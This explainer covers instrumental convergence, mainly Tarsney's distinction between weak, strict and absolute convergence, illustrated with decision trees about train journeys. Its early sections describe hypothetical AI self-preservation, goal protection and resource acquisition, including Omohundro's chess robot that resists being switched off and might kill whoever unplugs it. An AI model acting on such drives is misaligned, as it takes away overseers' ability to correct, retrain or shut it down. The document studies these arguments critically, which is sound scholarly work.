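# Convergent Instrumental Goals: Weak, Strict and Absolute Convergence

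## Final goals, instrumental goals and the claim that some means serve most ends

A convergent instrumental goal is a means that agents with very different aims would all have reason to pursue. Money is a familiar human example, since it is useful both to a person who wants to raise a family and to a person who wants to sail round the world. The idea matters in the study of artificial intelligence because researchers may know very little about an advanced system's final goals but still want to predict some of its behaviour. The usual candidates are staying in operation, holding resources and having power over events. Writers have meant several things by the claim that most goals favour a given means, and how much the claim lets anyone predict depends on which meaning is used. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney distinguishes three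 strengths of the claim, which are weak, strict and absolute convergence.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so serves its final goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives the example of a person who puts up an umbrella to stay dry. The reason for putting it up disappears if the umbrella is full of holes or if the person would rather get wet. An instrumental reason therefore depends on both what the agent wants and what the means would do. Sharadin contrasts the umbrella with an imaginary button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent has a reason to press that button, whatever its goals are. Real means fall between these two cases, and the argument over convergence is about which of them serve nearly as wide a range of goals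 as the button.

Philosophers used the idea long before anyone applied it to machines. John Rawls argued that people with different conceptions of a good life would all want certain "primary goods". Kant, on a common reading, held that limited beings will sometimes need help whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world where people help one another. These older arguments all reached agreeable conclusions, as Sharadin remarks, but most of the arguments about AI do not.

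### From basic drives to a general thesis

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) traces an early version of this idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) turned this kind of story into a general argument that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

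In a talk the same year, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro made the case with the example of a chess robot. A robot that cares only about chess has reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. More space, time, matter and energy would help with almost any goal, so the robot has reason to acquire those too. It also has reason to protect its goal, because a future self with a different goal would work for something else. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes the drives as instrumental subgoals that follow from maximising expected utility, and points out that a simple chess goal gives the robot no reason not to kill a person who keeps trying to unplug it.

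Omohundro allowed from the start that a system might rewrite its goal in some cases. It might do so if the goal referred to the system's own stored goals, or if storing all of it took too many resources. It might also do so in a conflict, to deter an opponent with a visible commitment to retaliate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its name and the formulation that later writers most often start from. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) begins with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A very intelligent system might care only about making paperclips, or about counting the grains of sand on one island, so we can't infer its final goals from its intelligence alone. The instrumental convergence thesis makes such systems somewhat more predictable. Bostrom writes that certain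 instrumental values are convergent in the sense that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this holds "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. For example, people don't have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies.

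There are five values on Bostrom's list:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists can go on working for a goal that lies in the future.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals: an agent is more likely to serve those goals later if it still has them.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more knowledge tend to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
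- Resource acquisition: with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

The list comes with many conditions. A software agent that can copy itself may care little about any particular body. One that wants others to trust it may adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for knowledge of its own, and one that arrives after its competitors have secured all the accessible resources may have nothing left to acquire. But Bostrom also notes that even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips could give an agent reason to acquire resources without limit if doing so had no downside, because it could always check its count once more. Later critics have gone further on individual items. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not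 require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

### Outcomes, lotteries and decision trees

To test a claim like Bostrom's, one needs goals and options in a form that permits calculation. Tarsney takes that form from decision theory. An outcome is one of the ways things can finally turn out. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent values more, and so represents the agent's final goals. With finitely many outcomes, all the numbers can lie between 0 and 1. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

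u(l) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

A decision tree lays out choices and chance events in order. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, at a chance node each branch has a fixed probability, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies an action, or a random mixture of actions, for every choice node, and each strategy produces one lottery. A subtree is the part of the tree that remains after a choice. The relevant feature of a subtree is the set of lotteries the agent can still bring about.

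Suppose a traveller at a station can end the day on the coast, in the mountains or back at home. The direct train reaches the coast with probability 0.8 and otherwise returns home. A slower train runs to a junction, where the traveller can change to a coast line or a mountain line. Each of these lines reaches its destination with probability 0.6.

```
station ─┬─ direct train ──────────── coast 0.8, home 0.2
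         └─ junction ─┬─ coast line ── coast 0.6, home 0.4
                      └─ mountain line ─ mountains 0.6, home 0.4
```

The traveller assigns utility 1 to the coast, 0.5 to the mountains and 0 to home. The direct train offers a single lottery, worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. At the junction, the coast line is worth 0.6 and the mountain line 0.3, and choosing between them at random is worth no more than taking the better one. The value of a subtree, which Tarsney writes u(t), is the expected utility of the best lottery in it. The junction is therefore worth 0.6, less than the direct train, so the traveller takes the direct train.

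A permutation of outcomes rearranges them. Applying it to a utility function reassigns the same utilities among the outcomes, and applying it to a lottery reassigns the probabilities. For example, swapping coast and mountains turns the coast line's lottery into the mountain line's. The utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 can be assigned to three outcomes in six ways, which gives six travellers with different final goals.

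| Coast | Mountains | Home | Value of direct train | Value of junction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | direct |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | direct |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | junction |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | junction |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | junction |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | junction |

Neither option suits everyone, and the same is true of choices that don't involve trains. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each act. A convergence claim can therefore only be about how many goals favour a means, or how likely an agent is to have a goal that does.

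All of this treats the agent as an expected utility maximiser, which is a substantive assumption. Omohundro defends it by arguing that agents who depart from it are vulnerable to losses. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments but adopts the assumption anyway, because it concerns how an agent pursues its goals and leaves open what those goals are.

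### What Bostrom's sentence leaves open

Four of the six travellers go to the junction, but that majority depends on the utility assigned to the second-best outcome. If it is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the traveller who likes the mountains best and home least gets 0.72 from the direct train and still only 0.6 from the junction, so takes the direct train instead. The other five choose as before, and the count becomes three against three. Bostrom refers to a "wide range of final goals" but gives no measure for weighting each group of travellers. A range of goals can also be wide in the sense of varied and still make up a small share of all possible goals.

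Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, gives an explicit but rough measure. It counts a class of strategies as convergent if the class contains the best policy for "most compactly describable goals". The semi-formal version starts with all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language. It keeps those that could serve as utility functions and that a realistic amount of computing power could evaluate and plan for. The class is convergent if it seems that at least 90% of these would lead to policies in it. The article presents the threshold as arbitrary and leaves the count to intuition, but it does specify a population of goals. That population strongly favors goals with short descriptions, which makes it quite unlike the set of all possible utility functions, so a means could be convergent over one and not the other.

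The "wide range of situations" has no measure either, and one is harder to supply. Bostrom's exceptions mostly depend on features of the situation, such as who else is around, how many resources things take and who acted first. Gallow knows of a natural way to assign probabilities to an agent's possible desires but not to the decisions it might face, and so fixes a decision first and then asks which choice randomly selected desires would favour. Tarsney instead looks for rankings of options that give the same kind of prediction in every pairwise choice where they apply.

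The phrase "increase the chances" leaves open what a strategy is being compared with. Paying one seller $20,000 for a plane ticket does far more for a traveller's goal of reaching San Francisco than staying at home, but another seller charges $400. The Arbital article uses this case to show that a strategy must be compared with its alternatives, not only with inaction. It is convergent only if no alternative outside its class does better for most goals. Very general strategies such as "acquire resources" have a fair chance of meeting this condition, while narrow ones such as mining with pickaxes will usually be worse than some alternative. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of the two accounts in the philosophical literature, one based on probability and one on "fit", supports the alarming conclusions.

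### Being useful and being pursued

Gallow splits Bostrom's sentence at the word "implying" into two theses. The convergent instrumental value thesis is that it would likely be valuable for an agent to *have* power, technology, resources and so on. The instrumental convergence thesis is that it will likely be rational for the agent to *pursue* them. Gallow denies that the first implies the second. Being a billionaire might well serve Gallow's ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is worth less to Gallow than the time it would take to get, and the attempt might fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the pursuit requires, the odds of success and what else the agent could be doing. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and improve its own mind first.

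The railway example has the same structure. The traveller who values the mountains at 1, the coast at 0.9 and home at 0 would benefit from a choice of destination, because a mountain service as reliable as the direct train would be worth 0.8, against 0.72 for the coast. But that choice is available only at the junction, where reliability falls to 0.6, so the traveller does not go there.

Gallow finds the same slide in the common remark that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain resources. The remark may mean that resources would be valuable to the system if it had them, or that seeking them would be rational. The first claim is easier to defend, but only the second bears on how the system would behave. Some people reply that the drawbacks of seeking resources would be so small for a superintelligent system that if resources would be valuable to it, seeking them would be rational. Gallow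 answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems right about whatever the agent has to sacrifice, but it is less convincing about the probability of failure, which greater ability can reduce regardless of what the agent wants.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the same distinction, using the names Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and notes that several later writers state only the claim about usefulness. In Thorstad's example, money from a bank robbery would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. The paper also separates Goal Pursuit from the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic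 degree.

A weaker notion, instrumental pressure, covers the robbery case without predicting a robbery. *Instrumental pressure* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines it as a reason to bring something about that other considerations may outweigh. A paperclip maximiser with an added penalty for killing people still has a reason to turn them into paperclips, but the penalty gives it a reason not to. An observer who knows only that the pressure exists cannot tell which reason is stronger.

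The formal definitions of convergence concern what an agent would choose, all things considered. Tarsney represents an agent's instrumental goals by its dispositions to choose between subtrees, and a subtree already includes whatever the agent gives up or risks after taking that branch. If a means would be good to have but getting it requires giving up or risking too much, the agent does not take that branch. On this approach, the claim that most final goals make a means worth pursuing roughly means that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it.

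## What it means to draw a utility function at random

The phrase "most final goals" makes sense only if we can measure sets of goals. With three outcomes, a utility function is a list of three numbers between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The cube contains infinitely many points. If some travellers would take one train and some another, each group usually covers infinitely many points too. We can pair the two groups' points one to one even if one group fills only a thin slice of the cube, so counting goals can't show which train most of them favour. For the same reason, Gallow's proof that infinitely many sets of desires favour each of two differing acts is not evidence against the convergence thesis.

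A probability distribution provides the missing measure. It assigns a probability to each region of the cube, so "most goals favour the junction" means that the goals favouring the junction have a total probability above one half. But there are also infinitely many distributions, and choosing one needs a justification. Instead of choosing one, Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by imposing only the conditions that ignorance seems to support, and accepts a convergence claim only if it holds for every distribution that meets them. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are random draws, and whether ignorance is the right starting point for predicting them is a separate question.

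### Three conditions on the distribution

A distribution is permutation-symmetric if swapping utilities between outcomes never changes a probability. Formally, for every permutation π of the outcomes and every set S of utility functions with a well-defined volume:

P(π(S)) = P(S)

Permutation symmetry expresses the lack of any prior reason to think that the agent favours one outcome over another. It requires more than giving every outcome the same chance of having each utility. Suppose three equally likely travellers have utilities for coast, mountains and home of (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 1). Each destination is worth 1, 0.5 or 0 with probability one third, but two of the three travellers prefer the coast to the mountains. Permutation symmetry rules this out by requiring all six arrangements of 1, 0.5 and 0 to be equally likely.

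Without permutation symmetry, a known preference for one outcome can by itself determine which choice we predict. An observer who is 99% sure that the traveller values the coast at 1 and everything else at 0 can be almost sure that the traveller will take the direct train, but that prediction comes from knowing the traveller's goal. Given any two options with different lotteries, we can make "most" agents choose either one by putting enough probability on goals that favour it.

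Regularity requires the distribution to give some probability to every part of the cube that takes up space:

P(S) > 0 whenever S has non-zero volume

An ignorant observer can't rule out any utility function in advance. Tarsney states this condition for regions of utility functions because any single function has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

To see what goes wrong without regularity, consider a station with three branch lines, one each for the coast, the mountains and home. Each line reaches its own destination with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. A second station has the same three lines plus a fourth, which reaches the coast or the mountains with probability 0.5 each. If every traveller values exactly one destination at 1 and the others at 0, none of them would choose the fourth line, because it offers at most a 0.5 chance of their favourite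 destination and another line offers 0.6. The second station would then be no more attractive than the first. But a traveller who values the coast at 1, the mountains at 0.9 and home at 0 gets 0.95 from the fourth line and at most 0.78 from the others. The gap is 0.17, so any traveller whose utilities all lie within 0.085 of these would also choose the fourth line. Those travellers fill a region with non-zero volume, so regularity guarantees that they have non-zero probability, though even one in a billion would be enough to satisfy it.

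Almost sure non-uniformity concerns agents that value all outcomes equally. The distribution must give them probability zero:

P(u(o₁) = u(o₂) = … = u(oₙ)) = 0

In the cube, the utility functions that value every outcome equally form the diagonal line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). A line has no volume, so the condition excludes only distributions that give this line positive probability. The reason for the condition has less to do with ignorance than with what counts as an agent. A system that values every outcome equally has, in effect, no final goals, and Tarsney does not regard it as an agent. Gallow describes a maximally indifferent agent of this kind, for whom every act is equally rational.

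If indifferent agents were included, predictions that hold for everyone else would no longer be certain. Suppose a traveller chooses between a pass to any one of three destinations and a surprise ticket that leads to each with probability one third. Everyone with a preference takes the pass, because the best of three utilities that are not all equal is higher than their average. If 10% of travellers are indifferent and toss a coin, the probability of the pass falls from 100% to 95%. Predictions about what the majority chooses can still hold. If 60% of the travellers with preferences would choose some option, adding the same 10% of coin-tossers lowers the figure only to 59%. The condition does not exclude agents who are almost indifferent. Someone with utilities (0.5, 0.5, 0.501) takes the pass just as reliably as someone who cares a great deal about the destination.

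### How much the conditions leave open

With three outcomes, we can say exactly what the conditions fix. An expected utility maximiser makes the same choices if we add a constant to all its utilities or multiply them all by a positive number. For example, a traveller with utilities (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) chooses exactly as one with utilities (1, 0.5, 0) does. The agent's choices therefore depend only on how it ranks the outcomes and on r, the position of the middle outcome on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Both of these travellers have r = 0.5, while a traveller with r = 0.9 finds the second-best destination almost as good as the best.

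Permutation symmetry makes the six orders equally likely, apart from ties, and gives r the same distribution in each. Regularity requires r to have a positive probability of falling in any given interval between 0 and 1. Otherwise, r can have any distribution.

If the utility of each outcome is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, all three conditions hold and r is also uniform between 0 and 1. If instead one outcome chosen at random is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, r is always 0. Tarsney calls agents close to this pattern "hard to please" because they find most outcomes about as bad as possible. Agents are "easy to please" if they are close to the opposite pattern, where one random outcome is worth 0, the rest are worth 1, and r is always 1.

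The exact hard-to-please and easy-to-please distributions fail regularity because they put all their probability on three corners of the cube. Mixing in a little of the independent uniform distribution fixes this. For example, we could draw from the hard-to-please distribution with probability 0.9 and from the independent uniform distribution with probability 0.1. Every region with volume then has positive probability, the symmetry is preserved, and the line of indifferent agents still has probability zero. Raising 0.9 closer to 1, to 0.999 for instance, makes the mixture as close to the original as we want.

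The table applies these distributions to two choices. The first is the earlier example's choice between the junction and the direct train. The second is between the surprise ticket and a ticket that is certain to lead to the coast.

| Distribution | Chance of choosing the junction over the direct train | Chance of choosing the surprise ticket over the coast ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform utilities | 0.63 | 0.50 |
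| 90% hard to please, 10% uniform | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 90% easy to please, 10% uniform | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The junction is the more likely choice in every row. Taking the coast line at the junction instead of the direct train moves 0.2 of probability from the coast to home. Everyone who prefers home to the coast therefore goes to the junction, and permutation symmetry makes that preference as likely as its opposite. Some travellers who prefer the coast to home also go to the junction, because they like the mountains much better than either. Regularity ensures that this group has some probability, so the junction's share is always above one half. The exact share depends on r. Four of the six orders favour the junction if r is below 0.75, and only three do if r is higher.

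For the surprise ticket, the conditions don't even determine which option is more likely. Travellers who like the coast best buy the coast ticket, and those who like it least take the surprise. The result therefore depends on those who rank it second. For them the coast ticket is worth r and the surprise ticket is worth (1 + r)/3, so they take the surprise if r is below 0.5 and the coast ticket if it is above. Hard-to-please agents gamble because a guaranteed second choice is worth almost nothing to them, while easy-to-please agents are nearly satisfied with it.

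Drawing utilities independently and uniformly requires assumptions that ignorance alone does not justify. A distribution can be uniform on only one scale. If we draw three numbers uniformly and use their squares as utilities, all three conditions still hold, but the chance of the surprise ticket rises from 0.50 to about 0.54. Ignorance gives us no reason to prefer the numbers to their squares. Independence is a further assumption, which implies that knowing how much an agent values one outcome gives us no information about how much it values the others. But if we learn that a hard-to-please agent values the coast at 1, we know that it values everything else at 0. Tarsney assumes neither uniformity nor independence. Gallow assumes independence and a mean-symmetric distribution, in which each outcome's utility is as likely to lie a given amount above its mean as below it.

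The same sensitivity appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent collects rewards from the states it visits. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes an example with three courses of action. If each state's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, one course is optimal with probability 10/24 and the other two with probability 7/24 each. If rewards are instead uniform between 0 and 1, these probabilities are (3 − γ)/6 and (3 + γ)/12, where γ is the discount rate, which sets the weight given to later rewards. The favoured course then has a probability of one half when only immediate rewards matter, and its advantage disappears as γ approaches 1. Both distributions treat all states alike, but the size of the advantage differs between them unless γ is 0.5.

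Permutation symmetry leaves more undetermined when there are more outcomes. With a hundred outcomes instead of three, 98 utilities lie between the worst and the best instead of one, and the symmetry does not determine how they are spread.

### The random agent

A random agent, in Tarsney's sense, is an expected utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a distribution that meets the three conditions. When two or more options tie for the highest expected utility, it picks among them with equal probability. This definition and its setting also depend on several further assumptions.

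The number of outcomes is finite but must be at least three. With only two, an agent's choices depend solely on which one it prefers, and there is no intermediate outcome whose value can vary. One of Tarsney's proofs also requires changing one utility function gradually into another without passing through any that value all outcomes equally. With two outcomes, the utility functions form a square and those that value both equally lie on a diagonal, so any path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) must cross it. A third outcome turns the square into a cube, where a path can go around the diagonal.

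We assume the agent is certain that its utilities will not change and that it will keep maximising expected utility. This lets us value a subtree by the best lottery in it. For the traveller who values the mountains at 1, the coast at 0.5 and home at 0, the junction is worth 0.6 and the direct train 0.4. But if the traveller expects to develop a passion for the sea on the way and to take the coast line at the junction, the junction is worth only 0.3 by the traveller's current utilities, and the direct train is the better choice. The assumption also sets aside goal-content integrity, one of Bostrom's five values, because an agent that is certain it will keep its goals has no reason to protect them. Gallow's analysis, in contrast, includes decisions in which the agent can change its own desires.

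Gallow also considers cases in which someone has already predicted an agent's choices and rewarded it accordingly. The agent may then no longer want to carry out the plan that looked best at the start. This problem does not arise in Tarsney's trees, where every chance event has a fixed probability whatever the agent does, so the best plan at the start remains the best at each later choice.

Random tie-breaking affects the numbers. If random travellers choose between the coast ticket and a flexible ticket to either the coast or the mountains, and nobody values the two destinations equally, half prefer the mountains and take the flexible ticket. The other half will go to the coast with either ticket, so they toss a coin. This gives the flexible ticket a total share of 75%. If agents always broke ties in favour of the simpler ticket, that share would be 50%, and neither ticket would be favoured.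 If they always broke ties the other way, it would be 100%. The flexible ticket is never worse for anyone, but how strongly random agents favour it depends partly on how they break ties.

### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

All of these results concern expected utility maximisers, so they matter for AI only if advanced systems resemble such agents. A well-known argument that they will starts from Omohundro's point about wasteful losses. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that any process strong and general enough to produce a very capable agent should tend to eliminate such losses, so the agent's behaviour should look to us like expected utility maximisation. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, so the article claims only that humans will be unable to predict a specific, sizeable violation in advance. It also accepts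 that the argument may not apply to some designs at all.

Tarsney doubts this argument and cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley among its critics. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that no theorem connects avoiding losses with maximising expected utility in the way the argument requires. The theorem people cite most often, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. It contains nothing about losses. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

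Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness without suffering losses as a result. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. This is a gap in the person's preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. A person with such a gap might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. The person can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. This is a strong reply to the claim that incomplete preferences must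 lead to losses, although it does not show that advanced systems will have incomplete preferences.

Thorstad also notes that many arguments for convergence assume that agents maximise expected utility. Some evidence from current systems suggests caution about this assumption. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that seven language models ranked outcomes consistently when asked to choose between them, but wrote no better when good work would bring about an outcome they ranked highly.

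Tarsney's three conditions do not cover this kind of uncertainty. An agent with gaps in its preferences has no single utility function, so no point in the cube represents it. Regularity gives some probability to every region of the cube, but no distribution over the cube can give any to an agent outside it.

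## Weak, strict and absolute convergence defined

Tarsney represents an instrumental goal as a ranking of subtrees. For example, an agent that wants to keep its options open ranks subtrees by what it could still bring about in them, and takes the branch that leads to the higher-ranked subtree. A ranking may leave many pairs of subtrees uncompared and need not be transitive. The definitions specify how reliably random agents must follow a ranking for it to count as convergent. They refer to admissible distributions, meaning those that are permutation-symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform.

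- A reflexive ranking ≽ is **weakly convergent** if, in any choice between two actions that lead to subtrees tᵢ and tⱼ with tᵢ ≽ tⱼ, a random agent is at least as likely to take the action leading to tᵢ as the other one, whichever admissible distribution its utility function comes from.
- An irreflexive ranking ≻ is **strictly convergent** if, in any such choice with tᵢ ≻ tⱼ, a random agent is more likely to take the action leading to tᵢ, again for every admissible distribution.
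- An irreflexive ranking ≻ is **absolutely convergent** if, in any such choice with tᵢ ≻ tⱼ, a random agent takes the action leading to tᵢ with probability 1, again for every admissible distribution.

A ranking is reflexive if it relates every subtree to itself, as "at least as high as" does, and irreflexive if it never does, as with "higher than". Random agents never favour the lower-ranked subtree under a weakly convergent ranking. They favour the higher-ranked one by some margin under a strictly convergent ranking, and practically all of them choose it under an absolutely convergent one.

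Let H be the probability that a random agent facing a choice strictly prefers the higher option, L the probability that it strictly prefers the lower one, and E the probability that it values them equally. These add up to 1. Agents that value the options equally toss a coin, so a random agent chooses the higher option with probability H + E/2.

| Sense | Share of the higher option | Equivalent condition |
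|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 1/2 | H ≥ L |
| Strict | more than 1/2 | H > L |
| Absolute | 1 | H = 1 |

If H is 1, then L is 0, so H is greater than L and therefore also at least as great. A pair of subtrees that meets a stronger condition thus meets the weaker ones too. An absolutely convergent ranking is always strictly convergent, and a strictly convergent ranking becomes weakly convergent once we add that each subtree ranks equally with itself. A strict ranking can't include that addition, because an agent choosing between two copies of the same subtree is equally likely to pick either, which is enough only for weak convergence.

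### Every ranked pair and every admissible distribution

Each definition fixes the ranking first, then requires the result to hold for every pair the ranking compares, under every admissible distribution. If we could pick a new ranking for each distribution, convergence would be trivial, since we could always rank the more popular option higher. In the earlier choice between a surprise ticket and a certain trip to the coast, either ticket can be the more popular one, depending on how easy the travellers are to please, so no weakly convergent ranking can place either above the other.

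A single wrong prediction disqualifies a ranking. If a ranking predicts the more popular option in 99 pairs but the less popular one in the hundredth, it is not convergent in any sense, although we could repair it by deleting that pair.

Requiring the result for every distribution is also demanding. Take any utility function that does not value all outcomes equally, and rearrange its utilities among the outcomes in every possible way. An admissible distribution can put nearly all its probability on these arrangements. If more of them favour the lower option than the higher one, such a distribution makes the lower option more likely, and weak convergence fails. The junction passes this test against the direct train. Its share is always above one half, so a ranking of only these two, with the junction on top, would be strictly convergent.

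An observer does not have to know which admissible distribution an agent's goals come from. If two seem possible, the observer can assign a probability to each. The resulting mixture is also admissible, so any convergence result applies to it.

Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, reviews a theorem by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, which shows that the frequencies with which expected utility maximisers choose lotteries from menus determine the distribution of their preferences. Two distributions that produce different mixes of preferences must therefore give different frequencies for at least one choice. The definitions of weak and strict convergence allow for this because they require only that the same option come out ahead under every distribution.

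### Keeping one outcome or a choice of two

Suppose there are three outcomes, o₁, o₂ and o₃. One action leads to a menu with only o₁, while another lets the agent pick between o₁ and o₂. The earlier choice between the coast ticket and the flexible ticket had this form.

No agent does worse with the larger menu, so L is 0. If ties between outcomes have probability zero, H and E are both 1/2, and the larger menu's share is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, the same as the flexible ticket's.

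The share is lower if some agents value o₁ and o₂ equally. Let q be the probability that they do. By permutation symmetry, (1 − q)/2 of all agents then prefer o₂, and everyone else tosses a coin:

share of the larger menu = (1 − q)/2 + (1 + q)/4 = 3/4 − q/4

A perfectly hard-to-please agent is indifferent between o₁ and o₂ whenever its favourite is o₃, so q is 1/3 and the share is 2/3. An agent with any preferences can have at most one tied pair among three outcomes, and the three possible pairs are equally likely to tie, so q cannot exceed 1/3. Regularity also gives some probability to agents with no ties, so q is below 1/3. Under any admissible distribution over three outcomes, the share is therefore above 2/3 and at most 3/4. A ranking that places the larger menu above the smaller one is strictly but not absolutely convergent for this pair.

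### The role of the coin toss

In this example, ties between menus are common even when ties between outcomes never happen. Half of all agents like o₁ best, and they are indifferent between the menus because o₁ is on both. Lin notes that a random utility model can describe an agent's single choice only if ties have probability zero or the model includes a rule for breaking them. Ties here have a probability of at least one half, so Tarsney needs a rule. Lin instead records the whole set of best options, which would contain only the larger menu for half of the agents and both menus for the other half.

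*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses a third method. It defines the optimality probability of an action as the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it, so a tie counts in full for both sides. With no ties between outcomes, the larger menu would score 1 and the smaller one 1/2. The score of 1 means that taking the larger menu is never a mistake. This is much weaker than absolute convergence, which requires every agent with preferences to take the higher option. The methods still agree about which option is ahead, since the difference between the two scores is H − L whether we split ties or count them twice. Here that difference is one half.

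If agents always broke ties in favour of the smaller menu, the conclusion would change, and the larger menu's share would even fall below one half when some outcomes tie. But the coin that breaks ties does not have to be fair. If agents broke ties in favour of the larger menu at least a quarter of the time, its share would stay above one half under every admissible distribution over three outcomes.

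### Common misreadings

Absolute convergence holds with probability 1, which still allows exceptions of probability zero. For example, an agent with utilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) tosses a coin in every choice, even when one option is absolutely higher than the other. Tarsney notes that one could declare such utility functions impossible, but giving them probability zero is enough and formally simpler.

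These indifferent agents are the only exceptions, because the definition covers every admissible distribution. Suppose an agent with some other utility function u did not strictly prefer the higher option. An admissible distribution could draw three independent uniform utilities half of the time and a random arrangement of u's three values the other half, which would give u a probability of at least 1/12. That agent would take the higher option at most half of the time, so the option's share could be no more than 23/24. Absolute convergence therefore requires every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes to strictly prefer the higher option. The earlier choice between a pass to any of three destinations and a surprise ticket meets this condition.

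Strict convergence does not guarantee any particular margin. With n outcomes instead of three, the larger menu's share among hard-to-please agents is 1/2 + 1/(2n). With a hundred outcomes that is only 50.5%, because an agent's favourite is usually neither o₁ nor o₂. The margin can also shrink when the number of outcomes stays the same. If 99.9% of travellers are easy to please and the rest have independent uniform utilities, the junction's share is about 50.01%. Tarsney makes no quantitative claims about strictly convergent rankings, and says that such claims generally require precise assumptions about the distribution.

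A share of 3/4 also doesn't mean that each agent has a 75% inclination to take the larger menu. Suppose we offer the same agent the same choice ten times. If it prefers o₂, it takes the larger menu every time, and if it prefers o₁, it tosses a coin each time. The chance that it takes the larger menu all ten times is just over 50%. If the choices were independent, the chance would be 0.75 to the tenth power, or less than 6%.

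A ranking can be weakly convergent even if every choice has even odds. For example, a ranking could place getting o₁ for certain above getting o₂ for certain. Permutation symmetry gives each option a share of exactly one half, so both this ranking and the one that reverses the pair are weakly convergent. If one option ranks above another in a weakly convergent ranking, we can conclude only that random agents will not favour the lower one.

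All three definitions apply only to choices between two options, and the result can change if the agent has a third. Suppose the traveller at the station can also go straight home. Everyone who likes home best used to choose the junction, because the direct train is less likely to get them home. Now they all go straight home.

| Independent uniform utilities | Direct train | Junction | Straight home |
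|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 37.5% | 62.5% | not available |
| Three options | 37.5% | 29.2% | 33.3% |

The direct train is now more popular than the junction under every admissible distribution. Travellers who like the coast best always take it, and some who like the mountains best also take it because they like the coast nearly as much. A strictly convergent ranking can therefore be a poor guide to choices from longer menus. Gallow does consider such choices, and counts an act as convergent in a minimal sense if its probability exceeds 1/n on a menu of n acts.

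### Strength and coverage

A ranking that compares no subtrees satisfies the definitions of strict and absolute convergence, because it contains no pair in which a random agent could take the lower option. However, it predicts nothing. A reflexive ranking must relate each subtree to itself. If it makes no other comparisons, it is weakly convergent, because agents are equally likely to choose either of two identical subtrees, but it also predicts nothing.

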